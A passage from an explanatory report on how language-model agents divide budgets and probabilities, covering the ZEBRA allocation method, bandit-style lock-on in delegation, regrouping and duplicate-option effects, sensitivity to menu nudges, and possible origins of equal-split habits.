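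With direct allocation, the controller read the problem and the total budget and wrote down four amounts. ZEBRA, the method that Hamri and Talgam-Cohen propose, never asks the controller for amounts. It works as follows:

1. For each phase, the controller estimates how many tokens would achieve about 50% of the phase's potential quality, and how many would achieve about 90%. It also rates the phase's importance from 0 to 1.
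2. A program converts the tokens into dollars and fits a curve, quality = a(1 − e^(−bx)). Here x is the money spent, a is the importance rating, and b measures how quickly extra money stops helping.
3. A solver equalises the return on the last unit of money. It picks a cut-off, funds each phase until the next dollar would add less than the cut-off, and adjusts the cut-off until the amounts add up to the budget.
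4. The phases run, each with its own spending limit.

One version of ZEBRA adds up the quality of the four phases. Another multiplies them, so one weak phase drags down the whole result.

In one example, the problem was to find the longest row of gold trophies that a single swap could produce, and the budget was 1.8 cents. The controller rated refinement the least important phase, at 0.6, against 0.9 for writing the code. The adding version still gave refinement 72% of the money, because the cheap phases get close to their full quality for a fraction of a cent, while refinement keeps improving as spending rises. With that split, the last hundredth of a cent spent on each phase adds about 0.0013 to the estimated quality. When the controller divided the same budget directly, it gave refinement 44%.

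### Half the money for refinement, whatever the problem

Hamri and Talgam-Cohen ran each method 15 times on 150 problems, 50 each of easy, medium and hard. They scored the resulting programs from 0 to 1 on each problem's tests.

| Method | Score with 50% budget | Score with 80% budget |
|---|---|---|
| ZEBRA, multiplying | 0.540 | 0.558 |
| ZEBRA, adding | 0.526 | 0.561 |
| Direct allocation | 0.504 | 0.539 |
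| Equal split (25/25/25/25) | 0.488 | 0.499 |

Without a budget limit, the average score was 0.572. The equal split did worst, and with the 80% budget it scored slightly below direct allocation with the 50% budget. An equal split gives each phase a quarter of the money, which is more than the phases using the cheaper model can spend. On the trophy problem, the equal split left about half the budget unspent.

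The split under direct allocation was clearly unequal, but it hardly changed from one kind of problem to another. The table shows the average share of the budget each method gave to refinement.

| Problems and budget | Direct allocation | ZEBRA, adding | ZEBRA, multiplying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, 30% budget | 47.3% | 10.7% | 19.3% |
| Easy, 50% budget | 45.8% | 30.5% | 45.1% |
| Easy, 80% budget | 46.4% | 50.9% | 56.7% |
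| Medium and hard, 50% budget | 50.6% | 60.7% | 65.7% |
| Medium and hard, 80% budget | 50.9% | 71.3% | 71.3% |

With the 50% budget, direct allocation's average split on easy problems was 22% away from an equal split, compared with 13% for ZEBRA's adding version. On the harder problems it was 26% away, compared with 36% for ZEBRA. Judged by ZEBRA's estimates, direct allocation was too uneven on easy problems and too even on harder ones, so a pull towards equality doesn't explain these figures. Going from easy to harder problems moved 5% of the budget under direct allocation and 30% under ZEBRA's adding version.

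The controller may have settled on about half because its prompt described refinement as costing 17 times as much per call and using a lot of tokens. That is a good reason to give refinement more, so the result doesn't show how GPT-4o would divide money among four phases with neutral descriptions.

Two fixed splits help show how much the insensitivity lowered scores. Hamri and Talgam-Cohen took the average split from ZEBRA's adding version, with 51% for refinement, and applied it to every problem. With the 50% budget, it scored 0.505, almost the same as direct allocation, so the controller did no better by reading each problem than it would have with a constant split. They also tried giving each phase the share it uses when there is no limit, with 71% for refinement. This split scored 0.529, about the same as ZEBRA's adding version and 0.011 below the multiplying version.

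Direct allocation therefore didn't adapt to the problem, and its constant share for refinement was too low. A better constant share would have closed about 70% of the gap, but finding it required many unlimited runs of the same problems, which someone starting a new job wouldn't have.

Hamri and Talgam-Cohen also showed the controller the fitted curves and asked it to divide the money itself. It scored 0.498, no better than without the curves, and they conclude that the model can't match the solver even with the same information. The example prompt they print weakens this conclusion, because the curve for refinement doesn't include refinement's higher price, which is mentioned in a note. Under the printed curves, the budget is so large that even an equal split would lose less than 0.01% of the achievable quality. The controller may have divided the money sensibly for those curves but failed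 to correct them for the price.

### A job where an equal split was nearly right

The same researchers then tested 114 questions whose answers require combining several facts. GPT-4o-mini acted as the controller and did all three phases of the work, which were giving a first answer, researching sub-questions, and combining the results. The score, from 0 to 1, measures how well the words of the answer match the correct one. The budget was half of what the work cost without a spending limit.

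| Method | First answer | Research | Combining | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZEBRA, adding | 30.6% | 39.1% | 30.3% | 0.474 |
| Equal split | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.471 |
| Direct allocation | 67.4% | 21.2% | 11.4% | 0.430 |

Here the controller moved about a third of the budget away from an equal three-way split and got significantly worse answers than the equal split would have.

An equal split also costs nothing to calculate. The scores above leave out the cost of querying the controller, which is substantial when the whole budget is a fraction of a cent. When Hamri and Talgam-Cohen deducted that cost from the budget, ZEBRA's two versions scored about 0.43 and 0.44, not significantly better than direct allocation and below the equal split's 0.471. With the 80% budget, ZEBRA still clearly beat direct allocation after the deduction.

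Direct allocation was fixed only on average in this job, although Hamri and Talgam-Cohen describe it as fixed here too. The first answer received an average of 70% of the budget on easier questions and 64% on harder ones. Individual allocations varied widely, with standard deviations of 13 to 30 percentage points, compared with 1.5 to 4 for ZEBRA. The published averages don't include an equal-split rate, so some allocations could have been exactly equal.

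### Newer models

GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini date from 2024, so current models may behave differently. Hamri and Talgam-Cohen repeated part of the programming test with two newer open models, Qwen3.5-9B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, as the controller, while the GPT-4o models still did the work. On 60 problems with the 50% budget, direct allocation scored 0.484 with Qwen and 0.508 with DeepSeek, while ZEBRA's two versions scored between 0.529 and 0.539. Qwen also did worse than ZEBRA when it divided the budget for the question-answering job.

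The solver's advantage therefore isn't limited to the GPT-4o family. But these checks report only scores, not how the newer models divided the money. They may have given half to refinement, as GPT-4o did, or made a different mistake.

*AllocBench* (Wang and Xu, 2026) tested stronger models on a related decision, whether to spend part of a budget on building a reusable tool, which is worthwhile only if the agent uses the tool often enough. Claude Haiku, Claude Opus, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.6 Sol were all close to optimal when the problem was an abstract text exercise, and all failed when they had to build working tools. In a version where they wrote scripts that nobody evaluated, GPT-5.6 Sol stayed selective, but the other three still failed.

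A model that passes one of the tests described earlier, such as the one with two projects and stated formulas, may still allocate badly in a real job. Testers should therefore also use the kind of work the agent will do.

### Handing work to other agents

An agent that delegates a task usually gives the whole task to one other agent. *Self-Resource Allocation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a matching problem. Each agent has a quality and cost for each subtask, and a model decides which agent does which subtask. The paper compares the model's choices with those of the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for finding the best one-to-one matching.

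Suppose agent A charges £1 for the first task and £2 for the second, while agent B charges £2 and £6. Giving A its cheapest task leaves B with the second, for a total of £7. Swapping the tasks reduces the total to £4. Each agent gets one task either way, so you can't tell whether an assignment is good from the fact that the workload is equal. Every agent also gets exactly one task in the comparison with the Hungarian algorithm. According to Hamri and Talgam-Cohen's summary of that study, choosing workers in advance worked better than reacting as the job went on.

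Workloads can become unequal when an agent delegates many tasks in a row. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had a model assign 50 arithmetic questions, one at a time, to one of two other agents. One agent answered correctly 60% of the time and the other 50%, but the model had to learn this from the results. The researchers ran the test 30 times with each of three models: Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5.

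In most runs, all three models settled on one agent within the first few rounds and gave it nearly every remaining question. Sometimes they picked the worse agent and never switched. A standard algorithm designed to try the less-tested option usually ended up favouring the better agent.

Always choosing the better agent would produce 30 correct answers on average, always choosing the worse one would produce 25, and an equal split would produce 27.5. A model that picks one agent at random and keeps using it also averages 27.5, but with more variation between runs. Sticking with one agent therefore beats an equal split on average only if the model picks the better agent more than half the time. In further experiments with seven models, Choi and colleagues found that models told to balance trying new agents and using good ones often did worse than random selection, which spreads the work roughly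 evenly.

*Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (Wang, Ward and Zhang, 2026) reports the same behaviour in DeepSeek, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5. In each run, a model chose 100 times between two planets where it might find gold, with 200 runs per condition. Computer scientists call this a bandit problem, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits.

When both planets paid out 25% of the time, DeepSeek's choices averaged exactly 50/50 in one setting. But the standard deviation between runs was 45 percentage points, close to the maximum of 50, which would occur if every run chose only one planet. People in an earlier study averaged 49/51, with a standard deviation of 18 points. At zero temperature, between 90% and 97% of the models' runs chose one planet at least 80% of the time. The models almost always started with the planet listed first, and an early win then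 kept them there, a habit that averaging the runs would again hide.

Locking on did not lower the average payoff when the planets were equally good, and lowered it only slightly when one gave a reward 75% of the time and the other 25%. In the unequal case, the models chose the better planet in 95–98% of rounds at zero temperature. Locking on is riskier when the options have similar success rates. After one try of each option, the worse one looks better 6% of the time if the success rates are 75% and 25%, but 20% of the time if they are 60% and 50%.

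The planet experiment allowed only a one-letter answer without reasoning, so its results may understate what the models can do. Model size may also matter. In early trials for *Semantic Bandits* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B explored too little, while Qwen3-14B performed about as well as Qwen3-32B. But a larger model doesn't always avoid the problem, since GPT-5 fixed on one option in the delegation test.

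### One division and a hundred choices

A model could split a budget almost equally and still send every task to the same agent. Suppose it thinks one of two agents is slightly better and would split £100 between them 55/45. If it has to name one agent for each task, and always names the one it prefers, the split after 100 tasks is 100/0. The preference is the same in both cases, but only the budget split shows that it is weak.

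Feedback can widen the difference between choosing one option at a time and dividing a budget all at once. An agent that chooses one option at a time sees results only for the options it tries. If the first one succeeds early, the agent has a reason to stay with it and learns nothing more about the other. When the agent divides the budget all at once, it can fund every option and has no early results to mislead it.

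An older experiment, in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024), changed the answer format. GPT-4 pressed one of five buttons in each of 100 rounds. The best button gave a reward 60% of the time and the others 40%. When GPT-4 had to name one button, five of the ten runs never used the best button in the last 50 rounds. When it instead gave a probability for each button and a program drew one at random using those probabilities, no run did this.

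But GPT-4 then made the opposite mistake and kept spreading its choices widely instead of concentrating on the better buttons. The least-used button received about 8% of the presses on average, compared with less than 1% when GPT-4 named a button. An equal split would have given each button 20%. The typical payoff was also lower than with the first format, at least over 100 rounds.

The experiment used only ten runs per format and a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. But the prompts differed only in answer format, so the results are good evidence that changing the format can replace one error with the other. A tester who wants to know how an agent divides money should therefore not rely on how it chooses between options one at a time.

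### When researchers split the budget evenly

People who build agents also divide computing budgets, and an equal split can fail for them too. In *Where Does Harness-Optimization Value Live?*, Nguyen, Tan and colleagues (2026) tried to improve the written instructions that guide an agent based on Qwen2.5-7B. The instructions had four parts: the agent's role, its strategy, the format of its actions, and rules for checking its own progress. A search program had the model propose new text for each part and tested the proposals in trial runs.

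The researchers, not the model, divided the budget of 64 trial runs, giving each of the four parts 16. Testing and confirming a single change took about 16 runs, so each part had barely enough for one attempt. No change passed, and all four parts stayed empty.

The agent then completed 65.7% of 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation, compared with 64.2% for an agent with no added instructions. Since the two sets of instructions were identical, that difference is noise. When the researchers used 32 trial runs on the checking rules alone, the success rate rose to 76.1%. One new rule was not to repeat an action that had achieved nothing. Using all 64 runs on the checking rules gave 72.4%, a gain that narrowly missed statistical significance.

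This resembles the earlier example of a project that produces nothing until it has received 60 units, but the minimum number of runs each part needs doesn't fully explain the result. In another test with 120 trial runs, an equal split gave each part 30, which was enough for some changes to pass, yet the agent still did no better than with no instructions. On a second set of tasks, involving online shopping, concentrating the budget on the checking rules didn't help either.

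Concentrating the budget was also harder than the comparison suggests. To find out that the checking rules mattered most, Nguyen and colleagues tested each part separately with 32 trial runs. This took 128 runs in total, twice the original budget. These tests also split the runs equally, but they gave each part enough runs to show whether it should get a larger share.

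## What happens when the same options are regrouped

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct test of partition dependence in a language model's allocations. The studies of charity, portfolios and computing budgets described so far never regrouped the options. Cookson and colleagues came closest when they listed people's valuations by person or by good, but they kept the goods the same.

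*Artificially Biased Intelligence*, a January 2026 paper by Javad Keshavarz, Cayman Seagraves and Stace Sirmans, may have included the 1/n rule among the investor biases it tested. According to LeCompte's *AIs Only Human?*, the paper tested 48 models for 11 biases, using 25 pairs of prompts for each bias. The two prompts in a pair contain the same economic information in different forms. Schmitt's *Testing how AI makes investment-related decisions* (2026) gives the example of a bond described as having either a 90% chance of keeping its credit rating or a 10% chance of losing it. The models were much more likely to recommend an investment when the wording was positive.

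Schmitt's article names framing, anchoring, narrative cues, loss aversion and sunk costs, but not the 1/n rule. Neither summary lists all 11 biases, so it is unclear whether the paper tested the rule.

### How a list of events changes people's probabilities

The nearest evidence concerns probabilities. Dividing 100% among possible events resembles dividing a budget, and the list affects people's answers in a similar way.

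According to support theory, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed in 1994, people judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. For example, "the train is late because of weather, a signal fault or a missing driver" can seem more likely than "the train is late" because it brings more reasons to mind. The theory predicts that people's probabilities for an event and its opposite will add up to about 100%, but that their probabilities for three or more exclusive possibilities, judged separately, will total more than 100%. It also predicts that spelling out the parts of an event will raise its judged probability, which psychologists call the unpacking effect.

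Craig Fox and Robert Clemen found that when people assigned probabilities to a list of events, their answers leaned towards an equal split. λ measures the same tendency in budgets.

Suppose a manager believes there is a 40% chance that next year's sales will exceed £2 million, and has a λ of 0.3. If "above £2 million" is one of three ranges on a form, the manager reports 38% for it. If the form splits that range into three and leaves the other two unchanged, the manager's answers for sales above £2 million add up to 46%.

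### Three labels that add up to 1.14 or 0.71

*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) tested Jev, a "decision model" from TypeSafe that returns probabilities instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model, in September 2026. The researchers used 160 items, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applied. For 100 of the items, the labels were that a statement followed from a passage, contradicted it or did neither. The researchers asked separately whether the label was X, whether it was not X, and whether it was one of the other two.

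The probabilities for the three labels should add up to 1. Jev's added up to 1.14 on average, and exceeded 1 for 159 of the 160 items. Qwen's added up to 0.71 when the researchers calculated them from the chance that its next word would be "yes" or "no". When Qwen wrote out its probabilities instead, the average for a single label was within 0.01 of the correct value of one-third, which implies a total of about 1.03. The total of 0.71 therefore reflects the researchers' method of extracting the probabilities as much as it reflects the model.

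Jev's total fits support theory's second prediction, but neither system showed the unpacking effect. Both gave "Y or Z" a lower probability than "not X", by 5 points for Jev and 6 for Qwen, although the two phrases describe the same event.

A lean towards 50/50 between "yes" and "no" would explain some of Jev's errors. Its average was 38.0% instead of 33.3% for a single label, and 62.4% instead of 66.7% for "Y or Z". A λ of roughly 0.27 towards 50% produces both figures. But the same lean would have given an average of about 62% for "not X", and Jev's was 67.4%, very close to the correct 66.7%.

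Other models are more consistent. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven frontier models on the rule that an event's overall probability must equal the weighted average of its probabilities in each possible case. Two obeyed it to within about 2 percentage points on average, while three had persistent errors that varied from item to item. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that the models of that time often broke the rules of probability in ways that resemble people's errors. So a regrouping result from one model may not hold for another.

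### When "A or B" gets less than A

The study closest to a regrouping test is *When "A or B" Is Less Likely than A* (Noh, Hong and Kang, 2026), which tested the d3 family, a set of open decision models that answer multiple-choice questions about images. One question asked where a guitar was relative to a dog. The smallest model gave the correct answer, "upper left", a probability of 0.98. When the researchers merged "upper left" and "bottom right" into one option, the model gave the merged option a probability of 0.31 and chose "center".

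Noh and colleagues created 3,427 merged options from 1,050 questions. On average, the smallest model gave a merged option 11.5 percentage points less than it gave the separate options combined. The largest model, with about 30 times as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), still gave the merged option 5.4 points less.

A pull towards equality predicts the direction of the change, because two merged options take up a smaller share of the slots on the menu. But it can't explain the size. If the model's underlying probabilities for the answers stay fixed, the λ formula never gives "A or B" less than it gave A alone. Yet in 31% of cases, the smallest model gave the merged option at least 5 points less than it gave the most probable part alone. In the guitar question, an extreme example, the pair's share fell by at least 67 points. A model that gives one of three options 98%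 can have a λ of at most 0.03, so the formula predicts a drop of only about half a point.

Noh and colleagues found that the average of the parts' probabilities predicted the merged option's probability better than their sum did. The model apparently treats "upper left or bottom right" as half right, even though it is correct if either part is.

A training method called CORE reduced the problem. It presents each training question in several forms, with options reordered, merged, removed or added. CORE first sets a target probability for each original option, giving 70% weight to the untrained model's own answer and 30% to the correct one. It then regroups the targets in the same way as the options, so if A's target is 0.5 and B's is 0.3, the target for "A or B" is 0.8. The training then rewards the model for moving towards these targets.

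The researchers measured the remaining inconsistency as the total variation distance between the model's answer to the merged question and its original probabilities added up within each group. CORE reduced this distance from 14.8 to 5.8 points in the smallest model. The best alternative method trained on the same regrouped questions reached 9.4. Training only on correct answers to the original questions made the model more accurate but also more sensitive to the grouping, raising the distance to 19.3.

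### Copies of a wrong answer

Two teams have tested how repeated options affect decision models. In *Clone-Invariant Choice Heads*, Ahmmed and Tuhin (2026) gave a small model called Laya-421M a bank customer's question about a credit card's interest rate and fees. With four possible topics to choose from, the model gave the correct one a probability of 91%. They then added five rewordings of a wrong topic about finding a cash machine. The correct topic's probability fell to 17%, while the six cash-machine options together got 82%. Over 100 questions, adding five copies of a wrong option cut the model's accuracy from 88% to 56%.

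An equal split over the nine lines, which corresponds to a λ of 1, would have given the six cash-machine lines 67%, and the model gave them even more. Part of the cause is that these models divide each option's score by the total of all the scores, so copying an option gives it a second share. Laya also reads all the options together, and the copies raised one another's scores. In 32 of the 100 questions, a copy's score rose above the correct answer's before the division.

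Jev's answers shifted much less. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, started with two options, the right answer and the strongest wrong one, and added a rewording of the wrong one. Across 547 items where Jev had treated both answers as plausible, the right answer's average probability fell from 0.656 to 0.640. If the rewording had doubled the wrong answer's weight relative to the right answer's, that probability would have fallen to about 0.49. The wrong answer went from half of the options to two-thirds, but its total probability rose by only 1.6 percentage points, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.1.

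Rajput and colleagues also added 253 unrelated options to the two-option menu. An equal split would have given these more than 99% of the probability, but Jev gave them 6.8%. The added options still lowered accuracy from 85.3% to 81.4%.

The two teams' results aren't directly comparable, because one team added five copies and the other added one. But they make it unsafe to assume that extra listings increase an option's share in every system, or in none.

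### What carries over to a budget

The probability studies give a reason to test regrouping on budgets, since several systems changed their answers when only the list changed. Liu and colleagues' experiments on grouped evidence give a similar reason for models that write text. In a further set of 48 items, changing the grouping shifted decisions in all four models they tested, though by different amounts.

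The effect sizes don't transfer to agents that write out a budget. Jev, Laya and the d3 models return probabilities in a single step, whereas such an agent can notice that two lines are the same product and reason about that before allocating money. Their tasks also had one correct answer, so a model confident in that answer puts little probability on the other options, whereas most budgets should fund several options.

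A total like 1.14 can't occur when a model divides the budget directly, because the amounts have to add up to the whole. Such a total matters when a program has a model rate each option separately and then scales the ratings to fit the budget. With Jev's average figures, "Y or Z" as one line would get 62% of the budget and X would get 38%. If Y and Z were on separate lines, they would get 67% between them.

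Logic also constrains budgets less than it constrains probabilities. If A and B exclude each other, the probability of "A or B" must equal the sum of their separate probabilities. But two charities listed on one line may deserve less money than they would separately, for example if they share an office and need to pay for it only once. A regrouping test therefore has to make clear that only the list has changed.

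### What a seller gains from extra listings

How much a seller gains by listing one product under several names depends on the agent's λ. The following hypothetical numbers illustrate this.

An agent divides a £10,000 purchasing budget among four sellers, each with one listing. One seller deserves 20% on merit. With a λ of 0.5, the agent gives that seller 0.5 × 25% + 0.5 × 20% = 22.5%, or £2,250. The seller then lists the same product under two more names, so it holds three of the six listings. It still deserves 20% on merit, but its share rises to 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 20% = 35%, or £3,500.

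| λ | One listing of four | Three listings of six | Gain on £10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 20.0% | £0 |
| 0.1 | 20.5% | 23.0% | £250 |
| 0.5 | 22.5% | 35.0% | £1,250 |
| 1 | 25.0% | 50.0% | £2,500 |

The gain is 25λ percentage points regardless of the seller's merit. Even a λ of 0.1, which a small test could easily miss, is worth £250 here, and an extra listing may cost almost nothing.

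Each additional listing increases this seller's share, but by less than the one before. With a λ of 0.5, ten listings out of 13 would give the seller about 48%, and no number of listings could give it more than 60%. If the other three sellers also list their products three times, all four return to their original shares, and the agent has 12 listings to read.

A user who delegates a purchase to an agent may see only the result, not how the options were grouped, and £3,500 for one of four suppliers doesn't look suspicious. Someone filling in a form themselves could notice that three lines look alike.

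### How strongly agents respond to a menu's design

Experiments on other features of menus suggest that this influence matters in practice. In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) adapted a game in which the player picks one of several baskets of prizes. The player knows what each kind of prize is worth, but has to spend points to see how many of each kind a basket contains. They compared people with eight models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

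In some rounds, the game offered one basket as the default. People chose that basket 88% of the time, compared with 51% when there was no default. GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku chose it every time. Choosing the default was often sensible, because it was the basket that would be worth the most if all prizes had equal value. GPT-4o mini's average earnings rose from 143 to 180 points when it had a default.

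At the start of some rounds, the game suggested a random basket and revealed its largest number of prizes for free. People took the suggestion 37% of the time, and the models did so 62% to 99% of the time. Without suggestions, GPT-4o earned about 171 points, the same as people. With these early suggestions, people earned 172 and no model averaged more than 159, so the suggestions probably lowered GPT-4o's score by at least 12 points.

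*AI Agents Are Sensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, 2026), the later version of the study, reports that weak cues pushed models towards both better and worse choices. It covered 14 models, including some from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 families, according to *AI models are far more susceptible to misleading nudges than humans* (Dolan, 2026). When the game made it cheaper to look at a prize that wasn't worth checking, people looked there first 57% of the time, and most models did so 83–100% of the time. Newer models that reason at length only sometimes came close to human levels. Dolan reports the researchers' estimate that running agents with such long reasoning could cost 30 to 100 times as much.

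These experiments never regrouped the options, and the player picked one basket instead of dividing resources. They do show that whoever writes the menu can influence many models' choices with cues that affect people less. Cherep told Dolan that the same team had also found that agents were sensitive to such cues when shopping online.

A shopping simulation would be a natural place to test whether listing a supplier more than once changes its share of an order. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) describes a simulation called ACES, in which an agent searches a shop in a browser, reads the product listings and checks out. A tester could adapt it by asking the agent to divide an order for 120 identical items among four suppliers, then repeating the order with one supplier listed three times, at the same price and from the same warehouse.

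## Finding where the habit comes from

When an agent gives each of four advertising channels 25%, a tester can't tell why from the split alone. A tester who knows the cause can predict where else the agent will split equally and avoid a remedy for the wrong cause. As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment that isolates the cause in language models, but studies of related behaviour narrow down the possibilities.

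### Five possible causes

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing, which produces a base model. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant, usually by training it on examples of requests and good answers (instruction tuning) and then rewarding the kinds of answers that people prefer.

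A model could learn equal splitting in pretraining by imitating human choices, because its training text describes many budgets and estates that people divided evenly. It could also imitate written advice, such as articles on how hard it is to outperform equal weights. Later training could add the habit if the people who rate answers prefer even-handed ones. Equal splitting could also be a fallback when the model has little information, or a by-product of a tendency to produce round numbers.

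| Possible cause | Where equal splits should be common | What should make them rarer |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating human choices | Tasks in which people split evenly | Tasks in which people don't |
| Imitating written advice | Investing | Describing the same returns without investment terms |
| Later training towards even-handedness | Options that are people or groups of people | Using the base model, or listing things instead of people |
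| Fallback | Options with little description | Adding facts about the options |
| Preference for tidy numbers | Totals that divide into round amounts | Totals that don't |

Tidy numbers are the easiest cause to test, because the tester only has to change the total, such as from 100 to 120 for three options. If that raises the equal-split rate sharply, tidiness matters. But tidiness can't be the whole explanation, because 40/30/20/10 is as tidy as 25/25/25/25.

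The results so far don't point to a single cause. Models nearly always split money equally between identical appeals for help. Later training towards even-handedness could explain this, but so could other causes. GPT-4o, however, gave about half of a computing budget to one of four phases, so whatever causes equal splits doesn't affect every task.

### Human-like preferences and accurate beliefs

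If models imitate people, they should share other human biases too. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 16 questions, mostly from classic psychology experiments, though none tested equal splitting. Six concerned preferences, such as how much someone minds losses, risk or delay, and the other ten concerned beliefs, such as what a small sample shows or how likely an event is.

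The researchers put each question 100 times to 12 models released between 2022 and 2024. They chose a large model, a smaller one and an older one from each of four families:

- GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo
- Claude 3 Opus, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 2
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.0 Pro
- Llama 3 70B, Llama 3 8B and Llama 2 70B

They classed each answer as rational, human-like (making the mistake people usually make) or neither. For preferences, a rational answer followed expected utility theory, which weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability.

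In one question, the model receives $1,000 and chooses between gaining $500 for certain and a 50% chance of gaining $1,000. In a separate scenario, it receives $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Both scenarios offer the same final amounts, either $1,500 for certain or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the certain amount in the first scenario and gamble in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did so in all 100 responses, while Llama 3 70B never did.

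| Model | Preference questions with mostly human-like answers | Belief questions with mostly rational answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 5 of 6 | 10 of 10 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 of 6 | 8 of 10 |
| GPT-4 | 3 of 6 | 8 of 10 |
| Llama 3 70B | 3 of 6 | 5 of 10 |

The older and smaller models were generally less human-like on preferences and less rational on beliefs. Claude 2 gave mostly human-like answers to one preference question and Claude 3 Haiku to three. Gemini 1.0 Pro gave mostly rational answers to two belief questions and Gemini 1.5 Flash to five. Across the four families, preferences became more human-like with newer models and with larger ones, but only the increase with newer models was statistically significant.

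Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback makes preferences more human-like, while more data and computing power make beliefs more accurate. Their comparison can't isolate the effect of human feedback, because the newer models also had different designs and more training data, and none of the 12 models was a base model.

The researchers also tried to correct the biases by adding one sentence that told the model to think of itself as a rational investor who uses expected utility. This raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on preferences and 3.3 points on beliefs, although the evidence for the second figure is weaker. Telling the model to act as a real-world retail investor lowered the share of rational answers on preferences by 3.9 points.

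On three of the preference questions, adding a four-step procedure for calculating expected utility to the rational-investor prompt didn't help. Adding a summary of common human mistakes instead, with an instruction to avoid them, cut rational answers by about 29 points. Bini and colleagues blame information overload. Another possibility is that describing human mistakes makes a model more likely to imitate them. If so, warning an agent about the 1/n rule could make it more likely to follow the rule.

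### Why these results don't settle the case of budgets

Dividing a budget usually depends on both beliefs and preferences. Someone who splits savings between stocks and bonds has to estimate what each will return and decide how much risk to accept. If the pattern Bini and colleagues found carries over, a larger model would estimate the returns better but might also show the human preference for an even split. Its portfolio could therefore be closer to equal weights than a smaller model's, or further away.

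Tasks also differ in the kind and amount of judgement they require. Dividing money among charities depends heavily on preferences. The two-project task, where the formulas are given, requires hardly any judgement, so an equal split there suggests that the agent either did not do the calculation or did not apply it.

Another of their experiments did involve dividing money. Six models that accept images received price charts for 1,000 stocks and stated how much of 1,000 units of money they would put in each, with the rest going into a bank account. The larger models' amounts depended more on visually striking price movements, which also influence people. This suggests that human-like preferences can affect amounts as well as choices, but the analysis doesn't show how often a model invested exactly half.

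### Expecting an even split and choosing one

A model may have learned that people like even splits without having the same habit itself. Two papers by Stephen Pilli and Vivek Nallur show how easily researchers can confuse that knowledge with the habit in an experiment.

In *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents* (Pilli and Nallur, 2026), a chatbot asked people how a road safety commission should divide its budget between safer cars and safer highways. The only options were 50/50 and 60/40 in favour of cars. When the question didn't say how the commission currently divided its money, 102 of 130 people (78%) chose 50/50.

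The researchers then gave models each person's age, sex, country and other details, along with the conversation up to that point. They told the models to act as the participant, and compared their answers with what that person had chosen. The detailed results don't name the model, but their averages match GPT-4.1's. The published accuracy figures imply that the model answered 50/50 about 98% of the time under two ordinary prompts.

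GPT-4.1 could produce this result without favoring even splits more than people do. If 78% of people choose 50/50 and nothing identifies the rest, the best guess for every individual is 50/50. A model that guesses this way answers 50/50 every time, even if it estimates that 22% of people choose something else. GPT-4.1 also seems to have made little use of individual details, because replacing people's replies in the conversation with random text hardly reduced its accuracy.

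Another prompt told GPT-4.1 to be highly susceptible to cognitive biases, and the rate of 50/50 answers fell to about 12%. If the model associated even splits with typical human bias, the rate should have stayed high. However, the prompt named framing, anchoring and a preference for the status quo, and did not mention equal splitting. In one version of the question, 60/40 also came first, so the model may have followed the instruction by favouring the first number shown.

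The companion paper, *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026), used the same budget question and human answers, and added open models such as Llama 4 and Qwen3. In one condition, the models saw only the question, with no participant to imitate. This comes closer to testing the model's own choice, but Pilli and Nallur still scored each answer by whether it matched a person's, so the scores don't distinguish a model that prefers 50/50 from one that expects people to prefer it.

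A tester can check whether an agent's equal splits imitate people by asking it, in separate conversations, how it would divide a budget and what percentage of people would choose each division. The two-project task suits this test because its best split is 90/10. If the agent chooses 90/10 but predicts that most people will choose 50/50, it attributes the habit to people but doesn't follow it. If it chooses 50/50 but predicts that most people will choose 70/30, it probably isn't copying what it expects people to do. If it gives 50/50 both times, it may be imitating people, but it may also be using its own reasoning to predict theirs.

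### What a model falls back on when it knows little

The fallback explanation sounds natural, but a language model's own default, at the level of single words, is far from even.

In *The Direction of Ignorance*, Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026) studied how models in the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia families predict the next word when the text offers few clues. "In the Louvre, we can find the …" narrows down the next word much more than "In this world, we can find the …". With the vaguer opening, the models rely more on how often each word appeared in their training text.

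The researchers describe a word's probability as proportional to its frequency raised to a power, multiplied by how well the word fits the context. Suppose two words fit equally well, but one is 100 times as common. With a power of 1, the common word is 100 times as likely, and with a power of 0.5 it is 10 times as likely. The words are equally likely only when the power is 0.

The power fell as the models read more of a coherent passage, but it stayed high when the researchers shuffled the words. When they switched to an unrelated passage halfway through, the power rose again and then fell. So the models were responding to useful information, not just the length of the text. Larger models generally relied less on word frequency.

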